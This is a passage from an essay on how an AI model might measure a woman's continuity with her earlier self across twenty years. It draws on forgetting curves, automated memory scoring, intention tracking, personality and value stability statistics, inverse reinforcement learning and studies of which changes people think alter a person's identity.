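The diary studies disagree about the shape of forgetting. Linton's memories declined in a straight line, but Wagenaar, White and Storms all found a curve that drops quickly and then flattens. A common formula for such a curve is

$$R(t) = a\,t^{-b}$$

where *R* is the share of memories retained after *t* years, *a* is the share retained after one year, and *b* determines how quickly the loss continues.

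Suppose the woman had kept 70 per cent of a sample of memories after one year and 50 per cent after ten. A straight line and a curve with *b* at about 0.146 both pass through these two points. The table compares both with the consistency scores from the 11 September study.

| Time since the event | Hirst and colleagues, consistency | Invented example, curve | Invented example, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
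| About 1 year | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| About 3 years | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| About 10 years | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 years | Not measured | 0.45 | 0.28 |

If forgetting follows the curve, her memory score will hardly change between the tenth year and the twentieth, even if she changes a great deal in other ways. The choice between the curve and the straight line matters even more if the assistant divides her score by what is normal for the interval. If she has kept 45 per cent after twenty years, she scores 1 against the curve, which is exactly typical, but 1.6 against the straight line, which makes her seem to remember an exceptional amount. Few studies run for twenty years, so an assistant would often have to extrapolate.

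### Automated scoring

An assistant that talks to the woman every day would collect far more accounts of her past than human researchers could score. Psychologists have a standard method for scoring such accounts, the Autobiographical Interview. A person describes an event in as much detail as possible. Raters then count the internal details, which belong to that event, and the external details, which include general facts, repetitions and remarks about other occasions. Under the scoring rules, "he had a hat" contains one detail and "he had a brown hat" contains two.

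Scoring by hand takes about ten minutes per memory. In *Automated scoring of the autobiographical interview with natural language processing*, van Genugten and Schacter (2024) sped this up by training a small language model to estimate how much of each sentence consists of internal details. They added up the estimates for each account and compared the totals with human counts. The model seldom confused internal details with other content. An earlier program by other researchers had relied partly on the length of the account, so a talkative person with a poor memory could still score well.

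More recent work uses general-purpose models without special training. *Rich autobiographical memory recall benefits from both novelty and similarity* prompted GPT-4 to divide descriptions of events into pieces and sort them into episodic and non-episodic details. GPT-4's results correlated strongly with those of three human raters on 657 events.

However, a high count of internal details doesn't show that someone remembers anything. Van Genugten and Schacter's training and test data included future events that people had imagined and stories from a creative writing task. Human raters had scored these by much the same rules as real memories. If the woman invented a visit to a second refugee camp and described it vividly, she could include as many internal details as she did for the real one. The count measures how richly she describes an event, so the assistant would still have to compare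 her description with a record of what happened.

Tests in which people retell a story come closer to what the assistant needs, because the scorer has the original story. In *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o score retellings by 28 people, half of whom had mild cognitive impairment. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at about 0.65, so they accounted for only about 43 per cent of the variation in the human scores. ChatGPT-4o is now old, and current models would probably do better.

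*Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) describes a method for scoring recall of longer stories, of about 1,500 words. A language model divides the story into events. A second model represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, which a program uses to calculate how closely a retelling matches each event. GPT-4 divided the stories in much the same places as human readers.

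The assistant could treat the diary entry the woman wrote at forty-one as the story and her account at sixty-one as the retelling. It could compare them even if she used completely different words. But a vague account of heat, tents and long queues might match much of the entry and also fit almost any camp. The assistant should give more weight to details that someone who had never been there would be unlikely to guess.

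### Correct reports that are not memories

A detailed and accurate account can still have the wrong cause. Parfit's climber seems to remember a shout only because his companion described it later, yet his account would pass any test of accuracy. We know that the blow to his head ruled out a real memory, but an assistant will rarely have such evidence about the woman's memories.

The AI may also have supplied those memories. Suppose that every year it shows her a photograph from the camp, of a boy in a red shirt standing beside a water tank. At sixty-one she mentions the boy, the shirt and the tank. As with her diary entry about the camp, the AI can't tell from her words alone whether the photograph revived a memory or supplied it.

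The assistant could learn more by withholding some details. Storms did something similar with a program that hid every capitalized word in an entry, so that he had to supply the names himself. His memory rating averaged 5.26 out of 7 for the 502 entries where he correctly supplied both a person and a place, and 2.66 for the entries where he supplied neither, though some of those contained no names to guess.

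Suppose the woman's diary entry about the camp contains 20 details that the assistant can check. Over the years it has shown her 12 of them and never mentioned the other 8. She now reports 11 of the 12 and 2 of the 8. If the assistant counts everything, she scores 13/20, or 0.65. If it counts only the details it kept back, she scores 2/8, or 0.25. And if a stranger who had read the 12 details could typically guess one of the other 8, the assistant should correct for guessing:

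$$\frac{0.25 - 0.125}{1 - 0.125} \approx 0.14$$

The 0.65 mostly measures how well she has learned what the assistant showed her. The 0.14 is a better estimate of what she has retained from the visit, but it is based on only eight details, so remembering one more would change it considerably.

This check works only if the assistant keeps a complete log of its reminders. It also can't rule out other sources, such as a friend who was on the same trip or an album in the attic. And the woman can fail it on purpose by pretending to have forgotten something.

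How she describes the event may give some further evidence. *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time* cites earlier research in which true and false memories had much in common and were sometimes impossible to tell apart, though in most cases people recollected more when the memory was true. That difference might help the assistant judge many memories on average, but it would be weak evidence about any one of them.

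On the widest version of Parfit's account, the assistant can count all 13 details, but on the narrow version it has to exclude any that came only from the reminders. Unless it says which version it used, readers can't tell whether the difference between 0.65 and 0.14 reflects a disagreement about the woman's memory or about the definition.

### What happens to intentions

At forty-one the woman intended to repaint her kitchen, write a history of her village, learn Arabic and run a marathon. She fulfilled the first of these intentions that spring, and she still holds the intention to write the history. She has revised her plan to learn Arabic and would now be content just to read it. She abandoned the marathon long ago.

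If she remembers that she once meant to run a marathon, the memory connects her to her earlier self, but the abandoned intention does not. She still means to write the history of the village, so that intention does provide a connection. The revised plan for Arabic presumably counts in part, and the assistant would have to decide how much.

Carrying out an intention connects the stage of a person's life when they formed it with the stage when they acted on it. If a woman decides at forty-one to paint her kitchen and does so a few months later, the intention connects her at those two times. It doesn't directly connect her at forty-one with herself at sixty-one.

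Suppose the assistant follows 20 of her intentions from the age of forty-one. These figures are invented:

| Status at the later stage | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed earlier | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Being carried out now | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Still held, not yet acted on | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Revised | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Abandoned | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Score if completed intentions count as kept** | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
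| **Score if completed intentions count as lost** | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **Score if completed intentions are left out** | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

All three scores count a revised intention as half kept. The earlier comparison of stages A and B counted completed intentions as kept, so the woman gets credit at sixty-one for a kitchen she painted two decades earlier. Counting them as lost follows Parfit's definition more closely, but then someone who finished all her plans would score lower than someone who put them off for twenty years and still intended to carry them out.

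Leaving out completed intentions seems most sensible for the assistant's purpose, because the score then depends only on what became of the plans that could still connect the two stages. However, this leaves only 11 of the 20 plans after twenty years, so a mistake about one of them changes the score by as much as 0.09.

The result also depends on which intentions the assistant samples. Most of what a person means to do on a given day is errands, and nearly all of these will be finished or forgotten within a year. Her calendar would mostly contain short-term plans such as dental appointments, while her diary might contain more of her long-term hopes. A sample from the diary would produce a higher score over twenty years, even if the assistant judged every item correctly.

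Broad life goals last longer than particular plans. *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife* (Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues, 2021) reports on 251 people followed from about eighteen to about forty. Those who cared more than others about a goal such as family, wealth or religion at eighteen tended still to care more about it at forty, although the goals became less important on average. The study measured how important people considered each goal, so we can't infer from it whether anyone carried out a particular plan. The woman could care about helping the poor all her life and still abandon every specific commitment she made to them.

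### Why a matching act is not enough

Someone can do what they once intended without acting on that intention. The philosopher Max More, in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), imagines that Sarah decides to read the complete works of Aristotle but gives up the idea after a few months, without having started. Dr Megalos, a fanatical admirer of Aristotle, finds out, imprisons her and threatens to kill her unless she reads the works, so she reads them all.

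Sarah's original intention is one of the causes of her reading the books. If she had never formed it, Dr Megalos would not have learned that she had given it up, and she would not have read them. So the assistant can't identify a connection just by asking whether the act would have happened without the intention. More argues that there is no connection here because Sarah reads to stay alive, and her old interest in Aristotle no longer motivates her. He accepts some unusual causes, but only if they support the normal way an intention leads to an act.

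The test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the woman starts Arabic lessons at fifty-five because she has never stopped wanting to learn, and a week later her employer requires everyone in her department to take the same course. She would have learned the language even without her old plan, but the plan was still why she started.

An assistant could do a milder version of what Dr Megalos does. It might find the abandoned plan in its records, book lessons and send the woman a reminder every evening until she goes. The lessons would match her plan, and an unbroken chain of causes would connect the two, but she would be going only to stop the reminders. The case for a connection would be much stronger if a single reminder made her think again about why she had wanted to learn, and those reasons moved her again. More allows that some cases fall between coincidence and a direct causal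 link, and this is plausibly one of them.

Automatic payments raise the same problem for the instruction about famine relief. The woman's bank records might show that a tenth of her income went to charity every month for twenty years. If she set up a standing order at forty-one and never looked at it again, the later payments are almost no evidence of her intentions at fifty or sixty. The assistant would learn more from times when she had to act to keep the payments going, such as when she changed banks or her income fell.

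Other records have similar strengths and weaknesses. A calendar can show when she planned to do something and how often she postponed it, but a reminder postponed eleven times could mean that she still cares about the plan or that she hasn't bothered to delete the reminder. Drafts and notes for the village history could show steady work over many years, which would be hard to explain unless she still held the intention. Messages are the most likely to reveal her reasons. If she wrote to a friend at fifty-five that she was finally learning Arabic after all these years, her old plan was probably part of the reason, but it probably wasn't if she complained that her boss was making her do it.

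Finding out why the woman acted would often also reveal what she values. More points out that an intention matters to connectedness because of the beliefs and desires behind it. Her plan to keep giving rests on her belief that the money helps and her desire to prevent hunger. If the assistant counts the plan as a kept intention and the desire as a kept value, it may count much of the same evidence twice. If she has dropped the plan, the assistant has to find out whether she has also stopped caring about famine or just can no longer afford to give.

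## Stable values and traits as evidence

To find out whether the woman still cares about famine, the assistant needs evidence about her values (what she considers important) and her traits (lasting patterns in how she thinks, feels and behaves). Psychologists usually describe traits using the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They have measured these repeatedly in hundreds of thousands of people. This should be the easiest component score to estimate, although most of the published figures describe groups and the assistant needs to know about one person.

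### What a stability coefficient measures

Researchers most often report rank-order stability, which is the correlation between a group's scores on a trait at two different times. A correlation near 1 means that people have kept their places relative to one another, and a correlation of 0 means that their earlier places don't predict their later ones.

Suppose five people rate the importance of helping strangers at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and twenty years later they rate it at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is exactly 1, although all five people now care much less. Someone whose rating stays the same can also drop from first place to last if everyone else's rises enough.

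This happens with real data too. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports a correlation of 0.50 for agreeableness over six years. Over the same period, the students' average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), which can't be seen from the correlation alone.

Wright and Jackson (2022), in *Are Some People More Consistent?*, sort the ways personality can change into a two-by-two table:

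| | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| **Group** | Mean-level change: has the average score moved? | Rank-order stability: have people kept their places? |
| **One person** | Individual change: has this person's score moved? | Profile consistency: has this person kept the same pattern of high and low scores? |

The assistant needs the bottom row. A rank-order correlation of, say, 0.74 means that if the woman was one standard deviation above average at first, the best guess is that she will later be 0.74 above. The typical error in that guess is √(1 − 0.74²), or 0.67, so about two-thirds of people like her would end up between 0.07 and 1.41 standard deviations above average. The correlation doesn't mean that people have kept 74 per cent of anything, so the assistant shouldn't use it as a component score. If the assistant has measured her on both occasions, it can use those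 measurements instead of this estimate.

In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) calculated all four statistics for the same 1,795 Americans, who answered questions about ten traits in high school in 1960 and again fifty years later. The average rank-order correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after a correction for measurement error. The average score moved by 0.63 standard deviations, mostly towards greater maturity. On a scale measuring how well people work and accept responsibility, the average rose by 1.64 standard deviations, while the correlation was only 0.18.

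Damian and colleagues divided the change in each person's score by the amount that measurement error would typically produce, and called the change reliable if error alone would rarely explain it. On any given trait, about 40 per cent of people had changed reliably. Nearly everyone (97.9 per cent) had changed reliably on at least one trait, but only 0.2 per cent had done so on all ten.

An assistant could build a component score from this by calculating the proportion of traits on which someone shows no reliable change. The average participant would score about 0.6. However, the noisier the questionnaire, the larger a change has to be before it counts as reliable, so a person would appear more connected to her earlier self because the assistant had measured her badly.

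### How stable traits and values are

*Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022), the main meta-analysis of trait stability, combined studies published since 2005. It used 189 samples with 178,503 people to measure rank-order stability, and 276 samples with 242,542 people to measure mean-level change. Rank-order stability rose through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of an increase after age 25.

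An earlier meta-analysis, *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000), found that stability keeps rising until later in life. It estimated correlations of 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at thirty and about 0.74 between fifty and seventy. The newer results cast doubt on the last part of this rise, and *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* gives evidence that stability declines after fifty. The decline was clear among 15,465 Australians and less consistent among 21,777 Germans, and changes in health seemed to account for it.

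Roberts and DelVecchio's figures are all for an interval of 6.7 years, but the woman's two stages are twenty years apart, and correlations generally fall as the interval grows. The fifty-year figure of 0.23 is not a better guide, because those participants started at about sixteen, when traits are less stable than at forty-one.

Averages also don't show how people differ. Wright and Jackson followed 21,616 adults in four countries for up to twelve years and found that some were persistently more consistent than others. If the assistant had measured the woman several times in her forties, it could learn how consistent she tends to be, which would be more useful than an average.

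A more recent study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), combined eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants in total and estimated how average scores change between the ages of 15 and 90. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. These changes were similar in size to those in self-esteem and life satisfaction. But when 887 Americans were asked how much various things change over a lifetime, they expected traits to change less than almost anything else on the list. They were judging people in general, not themselves, but if the woman tells her assistant that she is the same person underneath, she may be partly repeating a common belief about personality.

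Wright and colleagues also distinguish net change, the difference between the start and the end, from cumulative change, which adds up every rise and fall. For conscientiousness, the net change was 0.48 and the cumulative change 1.91. An assistant that compares only two stages can measure only the net change. Suppose the woman cared about famine at forty-one, was indifferent at fifty, and began to care again at sixty after watching a documentary. Her ratings at forty-one and sixty-one would match, but it is doubtful that she *continued* to hold the value, as Parfit's definition requires. The assistant would need ratings from the years between to detect the gap.

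Researchers have followed values over long periods much less often than traits. The study of life goals between eighteen and forty, discussed earlier, is fairly close to a long-term study of values, although it mostly shows that people kept their positions relative to one another. Commitments may be less settled than traits, at least early in adulthood. *Identity development and the transition to adulthood under polycrisis* measured how young adults explore and hold commitments, and found stability coefficients between 0.41 and 0.49 after only about a year. People of that age are still deciding what to commit to, so the woman's convictions at forty-one were probably firmer.

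Wright and colleagues' combined surveys included the importance of religion, which is a value on most definitions. Its average rose by 0.35 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90, and its cumulative change was the smallest of the 32 characteristics they compared. This suggests that some values are at least as stable as traits, though only in their average across people.

The assistant also cannot fill the gap by inferring values from traits. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports stability coefficients between 0.73 and 0.80 for adults' traits, but its main conclusion is that political attitudes develop independently of them. A woman could stay as conscientious and outgoing as ever while her politics changed completely.

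### Resembling oneself and resembling everyone

If the assistant has the woman's own ratings from both stages, it can calculate a profile correlation. This uses the same arithmetic as rank-order stability but compares several ratings by one person instead of one rating by several people. Suppose she rated five values on a seven-point scale:

| Value | At 41 | At 61 | Population mean | At 41, minus mean | At 61, minus mean |
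|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people in need | 6 | 5 | 5 | +1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 5 | 4 | 4 | +1 | 0 |
| Status | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Security | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Adventure | 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |

If *x* stands for her earlier ratings and *y* for her later ones, the profile correlation is

$$Q = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{10 \times 11.2}} \approx 0.66$$

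where the bars mark her average rating at each stage. On this evidence she seems to have kept much the same values.

But most people rate helping others above adventure. Her ratings at forty-one correlate at 0.83 with the population means, and her ratings at sixty-one correlate at 0.94. Any two strangers who were both this close to the average would probably resemble each other as well. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, addressed this difficulty, which psychologists call the normativeness problem. His solution is to subtract the population mean from each rating and then correlate what is left, as in the last two columns:

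$$Q_{\text{distinctive}} = \frac{-1}{\sqrt{3.2 \times 2}} \approx -0.40$$

The table shows why the result is negative. At forty-one, she cared more than most people about helping, fairness and adventure, and less about status. At sixty-one, she is average on helping, fairness and status, and cares less than most people about adventure.

The correction makes a large difference in real data. In the fifty-year study, the average profile correlation was 0.37, but when Damian and colleagues paired teenagers at random with other people's answers from fifty years later, the average was still 0.25. The average distinctive correlation was 0.17, against 0.01 for random pairs. Women had more stable profiles than men because their profiles were closer to the average at both ages, and this difference disappeared in the distinctive correlations. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* warns that profiles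 are easy to misinterpret unless researchers separate the two components.

Subtracting the means also applies Parfit's idea that distinctive connections should count for more. It goes further than that idea, because a rating exactly at the population mean then contributes nothing. People seem to share some of Parfit's intuition. In experiments reported in *The Distinctiveness Effect in Social Categorization*, participants linked a person who both skydived and played tennis more closely with skydiving, the less common activity.

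However, the assistant shouldn't ignore shared values completely. Helping people in need is still one of the woman's two highest-rated values at sixty-one, and that is relevant to the famine-relief instruction even though most people rate it just as highly. The assistant should therefore report both results. Both are correlations, which can be negative, so neither can serve as a component score, which has to be a share. A simple alternative is to count the values on which she still differs from the average in the same direction as before. She used to differ on four and now does so on none, so her score for distinctive values is 0 out of 4.

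The distinctive correlation is also fragile because it uses only five items. If she had rated adventure at 2 instead of 3 when she was forty-one, the correlation would have been 0 instead of −0.40. If she had matched the population mean on every item at either stage, the assistant couldn't have calculated it.

Wright and Jackson warn that profile correlations also depend on the direction in which researchers score an item. If the questionnaire asked about indifference to status instead of status, her 2 would become a 6 and her 3 would become a 5. Her opinions would be the same, but the raw correlation would rise from 0.66 to 0.77 and the distinctive one would drop from −0.40 to −0.79, because the formula subtracts her own average across the items and reversing an item changes that average. If the assistant subtracts only the population means, it gets about −0.35 with either wording.

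A correlation also ignores overall level. If all her ratings fell by one point, both correlations would be 1, even though she cared less about everything. Wright and Jackson therefore also use the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of ratings. This sum would be 5 in that case, and it is 8 for the ratings in the table.

Finally, the assistant has to decide which averages to subtract. Damian and colleagues used the average for each age. If people generally care more about security as they get older, this method would count the woman's higher rating at sixty-one as ordinary ageing, whereas subtracting one fixed set of means, as in the table, counts it as distinctive of her. Age-specific averages show whether she still differs from her contemporaries in the same ways, so using them brings back some of the comparison with other people that made rank-order stability unsuitable.

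### Values inferred from behaviour

The assistant will rarely have ratings from twenty years ago, but it may have decades of bank statements and calendars. These record conduct, which is an uncertain guide to values. In the surveys that Wright and colleagues combined, average church attendance was almost the same at age 90 as at 15, although religion had become more important to people. Health limitations rose by about two standard deviations between those ages, and a person who can no longer get to church may still be just as devout.

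Suppose the woman gives to famine relief whenever

$$v \times e > c$$

where *v* is how much she values preventing hunger, *e* is how effective she believes the donation to be, and *c* is what giving costs her. At forty-one, *v* is 10, *e* is 0.8 and *c* is 6, so she gives. By sixty-one she has stopped. The same change in her bank statement could have any of four causes:

| What changed | Example | Does she give? |
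|---|---|---|
| Values | *v* falls to 5 | No, because 4 is less than 6 |
| Beliefs | *e* falls to 0.4 after she reads about wasted aid | No, because 4 is less than 6 |
| Circumstances | *c* rises to 9 when she retires | No, because 8 is less than 9 |
| Planning | Nothing in the formula, but she keeps forgetting to renew the payment | No, though 8 is still more than 6 |

Only the first is a loss of the value behind the instruction. The assistant can detect changed circumstances if it has her financial records. It could also watch when she gives as the cost varies, and might learn that she gives whenever the cost is below 4. But it still couldn't tell whether *v* or *e* had halved, because her choices depend only on their product.

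Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and looks for a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation and stands for what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine this function. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into conduct and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy *π*, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

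$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because we can always choose a planner that produces the same policy whatever the person wants. More data wouldn't help, since this is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

At least three absurd explanations therefore fit everything the woman has done. She may want nothing and act from fixed habits. She may want to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeed every time. Or she may want the opposite and always choose the worst available action.

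Preferring the simplest explanation would not help the assistant rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and showed that the absurd explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also barely changes the length. So if one explanation is that she wants to prevent hunger and is fairly good at it, another, about equally simple, is that she wants to cause hunger and is correspondingly bad at it.

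They also conjecture that any sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects a person in each kind of decision. They argue for this but don't prove it. Even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants to prevent hunger or cause it.

People nevertheless interpret one another's behaviour all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. An assistant needs such assumptions too. It might assume that the woman's choices reflect her values when the stakes are high and she has had time to think, or that a missed payment was a mistake if she was annoyed to discover it.

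Measuring change in a person's values requires a further assumption, because their ability to plan may also have changed. If the assistant assumes that the woman plans as well at sixty-one as she did at forty-one, it will interpret growing forgetfulness as declining concern about hunger. It will make the opposite mistake if it assumes that her values are constant and her concern has really declined.

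### Questions that stay the same

Political scientists face a similar difficulty when they ask whether judges have changed their views. Suppose a justice of the US Supreme Court votes for the liberal side in 62 per cent of cases in one decade and 38 per cent in a later one. The justice may have become more conservative, or the later cases may have required a more liberal outlook to support the liberal side. A simple model of each vote is

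$$P(\text{liberal vote}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where *θ* is the justice's position, *b* is how liberal a justice has to be to have an even chance of voting for the liberal side, and *e* is now the mathematical constant. The fall from 62 to 38 per cent fits a justice who moved from 0.5 to −0.5 while *b* stayed at 0. It fits equally well a justice who stayed at 0.5 while *b* rose from 0 to 1. The votes depend only on the difference.

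Martin and Quinn (2002) estimated the justices' positions term by term, assuming that each justice starts a term where they ended the previous one and usually moves only a little. Because the justices hear the same cases, if one starts voting differently and the other eight don't, that justice has probably moved. But if all nine drifted in the same direction and the cases drifted with them, the votes would not show the change.

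Bailey (2007) added a stronger link between periods. Presidents, members of Congress and later justices often say publicly whether they agree with an old decision. They are taking a position on the same question the Court decided years earlier, which helps to place people from different periods on the same scale. In psychological testing, questions that link two tests in this way are called anchor items.

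An assistant that serves one woman can't compare her with other people, so it depends heavily on anchors. Suppose she agreed to 12 of the 20 charity appeals she received at forty-one, but only 6 of 20 at sixty-one. Five appeals in each year were effectively the same, for the same cause and the same share of her spare income, and these are the anchors. If she agreed to four of the five both times, the drop came entirely from the other appeals, where she went from 8 out of 15 to 2 out of 15. The later ones may have been for causes she never cared about. If she instead went from four to one on the anchors, she is much more likely to have changed. With only five anchors, however, a single answer changes her acceptance rate on them by 0.2.

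Even then, the anchors would not show whether her values or her beliefs had changed. The assistant could try to hold her beliefs constant by asking whether she would give if she were certain the food would arrive. This sets *e* to 1 in the earlier formula, so she would give at any cost below 10 if her values were unchanged, but only below 5 if they had weakened. This works only if she accepts the premise that the food is certain to arrive and her answer matches what she would actually do.

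The assistant could also ask her about an old case, as Bailey did. Was she right, at forty-one, to give away a tenth of her income, given what she earned and knew then? If she says yes, her circumstances or her beliefs about aid may have changed more than her values. But she has to remember her situation at forty-one well enough to judge it.

All of these methods assume that an anchor means the same thing on both occasions. If a famine charity had been caught stealing donations when she was fifty-five, an identical appeal would mean something different to her at sixty-one. Using several anchors helps, because if her answer to only one changes, that anchor's wording or context is a likelier explanation than a change in her. If all her answers change together, the assistant can't tell from the answers alone whether she has changed or the meaning of all the questions has.

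The models also usually place each person at a single point on a line, such as from liberal to conservative. This may be reasonable for judges' votes, but it could miss a change like the woman's. She now wants to help her grandchildren instead of strangers, so she may have become more generous to her family and less generous to everyone else. On a single scale of generosity, the two changes could cancel out.

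## How to weigh the components, and whether there is one quantity

Even if the assistant could estimate all three component scores perfectly, it would still have to decide how much each one counts. In the earlier comparison, stage A kept most of the woman's memories but few of her values, and stage B did roughly the reverse, so the choice of weights decided which stage was more connected to the woman at forty-one. The assistant could take its weights from a philosophical account of what makes up a person, from experiments on how people judge one another, or from the woman's own view of herself.

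### More's ranking

Parfit listed several kinds of connection but didn't rank them. Max More ranks them in chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self*, largely by how much each kind shapes a person's character over many years.

He gives memory the least weight. Suppose a timid man with no interest in politics suddenly seems to remember giving Winston Churchill's wartime speeches. More thinks this man would have acquired some of Churchill's memories without becoming Churchill, and would probably draw different lessons from them. In the opposite case, someone loses every specific memory in an accident but keeps her values, projects and basic dispositions. More thinks we would recognise her far more easily than someone who had kept her memories and lost the rest. On his view, memories matter mostly through their effects. For example, remembering the refugee camp sustains the woman's concern about hunger.

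Ordinary beliefs rank just above memory. Most are used on only one occasion or affect little else, such as a belief about who the cleverest television comedian is. Religious and political convictions matter much more, but they include values and emotional habits as well as beliefs, as More points out. Dispositions such as generosity or caution rank higher because they last longer and affect how a person does almost everything. Abilities matter a great deal in the short term but less over decades, because people's values and projects strongly influence which abilities they develop.

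Values and projects rank highest. On the philosopher Stephen White's account, which More adapts, a desire counts as a value if many of the person's other desires support it. An alcoholic's craving may be his strongest desire, but it isn't one of his values if it conflicts with his wishes to stay healthy and keep his job. A desire also counts as a value if it is a commitment, meaning that the person wants something to happen whether or not she goes on wanting it. A project, such as the woman's history of her village, organises values, beliefs and plans over many years, and can explain actions that would make little sense on their own.

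Features of the same kind also differ in importance. More suggests judging each one by how many other traits depend on it, how many areas of life it affects, how long it lasts, whether it overrides conflicting traits, and whether the person would consider herself fundamentally changed without it. The total is then a weighted sum. He gives no numbers because he thinks they would suggest more precision than the subject allows.

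Giving extra weight to features because they last would raise almost everyone's score. Suppose the woman had five features of a durable kind, which people usually keep for twenty years, and five of a kind they usually lose, and she has kept four of the durable ones and one of the others. With equal weights she scores 5/10, or 0.50. If the durable features count three times as much, she scores 13/20, or 0.65.

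More's ranking also has an awkward consequence: the more seriously the woman meant her famine-relief instruction, the less the index would protect it once she changed her mind. When she said that her donations should continue even if she lost interest, she expressed a commitment in White's sense. Although More doubts that any commitment is completely unconditional, he would still give this one a large weight. Suppose she has become B, who has kept eight of ten values and traits, and the famine commitment is one of the two she has lost. If all ten count equally, her index with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.63, as before. If the commitment counts as much as the other nine together, the component score for values and traits drops from 0.80 to 8/18, or 0.44, and the index drops to 0.42. That is below the earlier threshold of 0.6, so the donations would stop.

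As with her bank records, a change in behaviour wouldn't by itself show that she had lost the commitment. More gives the example of a CIA analyst who leaves to lobby for changes in schools because of the same fear for American society.

### Experiments on which changes matter most

Psychologists have tested whether other people share anything like More's ranking. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five studies of how changes to different parts of the mind affect whether someone seems to be the same person.

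In the first study, 148 Americans read about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Afterwards he is either unchanged or has lost one faculty: his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated how far they agreed that he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). In the second, 209 people rated how much a person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent, after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In the fifth, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, at twenty-five, and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter the friend's true self.

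| What changed | Brain transplant (1 to 7) | Pill (0 to 100) | Friend after 40 years (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | Not tested | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Memory | 3.7 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 3.7 | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 2.7 | 37.7 | 29.7 |
| Nothing psychological | 2.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

Morality also came first in the other two studies, where participants judged which traits would survive if a soul moved to a new body or a person was reincarnated. Religious belief made no difference to the pattern.

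Scores vary widely within each category, which the averages don't show. In the pill study, losing traumatic memories scored 65.5, slightly more than losing empathy (64.3), while losing memories of commuting to work scored only 21.7. A single weight for all memories would count traumatic memories and memories of commuting equally.

The study of the old friend looks most relevant to a woman of sixty-one, but the assistant could use its results to rank either A or B higher. Suppose the assistant uses moral traits to represent all values and traits, and leaves out intentions. If it gives a weight of 36.1 to all her memories together and 62.3 to all her values and traits together, A scores 0.47 and B scores 0.60. But participants rated one change at a time, so the assistant could just as well give a weight of 36.1 to each of her 40 memories and 62.3 to each of her 10 values and traits. A would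 then score 0.61 and B 0.42.

The transplant study avoids this ambiguity, because Jim loses a whole faculty. Compared with no psychological change, losing his memories or his desires raised the rating by 1.4 points, and losing his conscience raised it by 2.5. If we use these figures as weights, with desires standing in for intentions, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.58. However, Jim can no longer tell right from wrong, while the woman still has a working conscience and now wants to help different people, so we may learn little from the experiment about a change like hers.

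These results also cast some doubt on the idea that distinctive connections should count for more. Nearly everyone has some capacity for empathy, yet participants thought that losing it would change a person far more than losing a taste for rock music. In the study of the old friend, participants thought a change affected his true self less when they thought the change was rarer. An assistant that weighted features only by how unusual they are would therefore weight them very differently from most people.

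Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real cases rather than imagined ones. They surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses of patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour. The three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree, so severity alone doesn't explain the difference.

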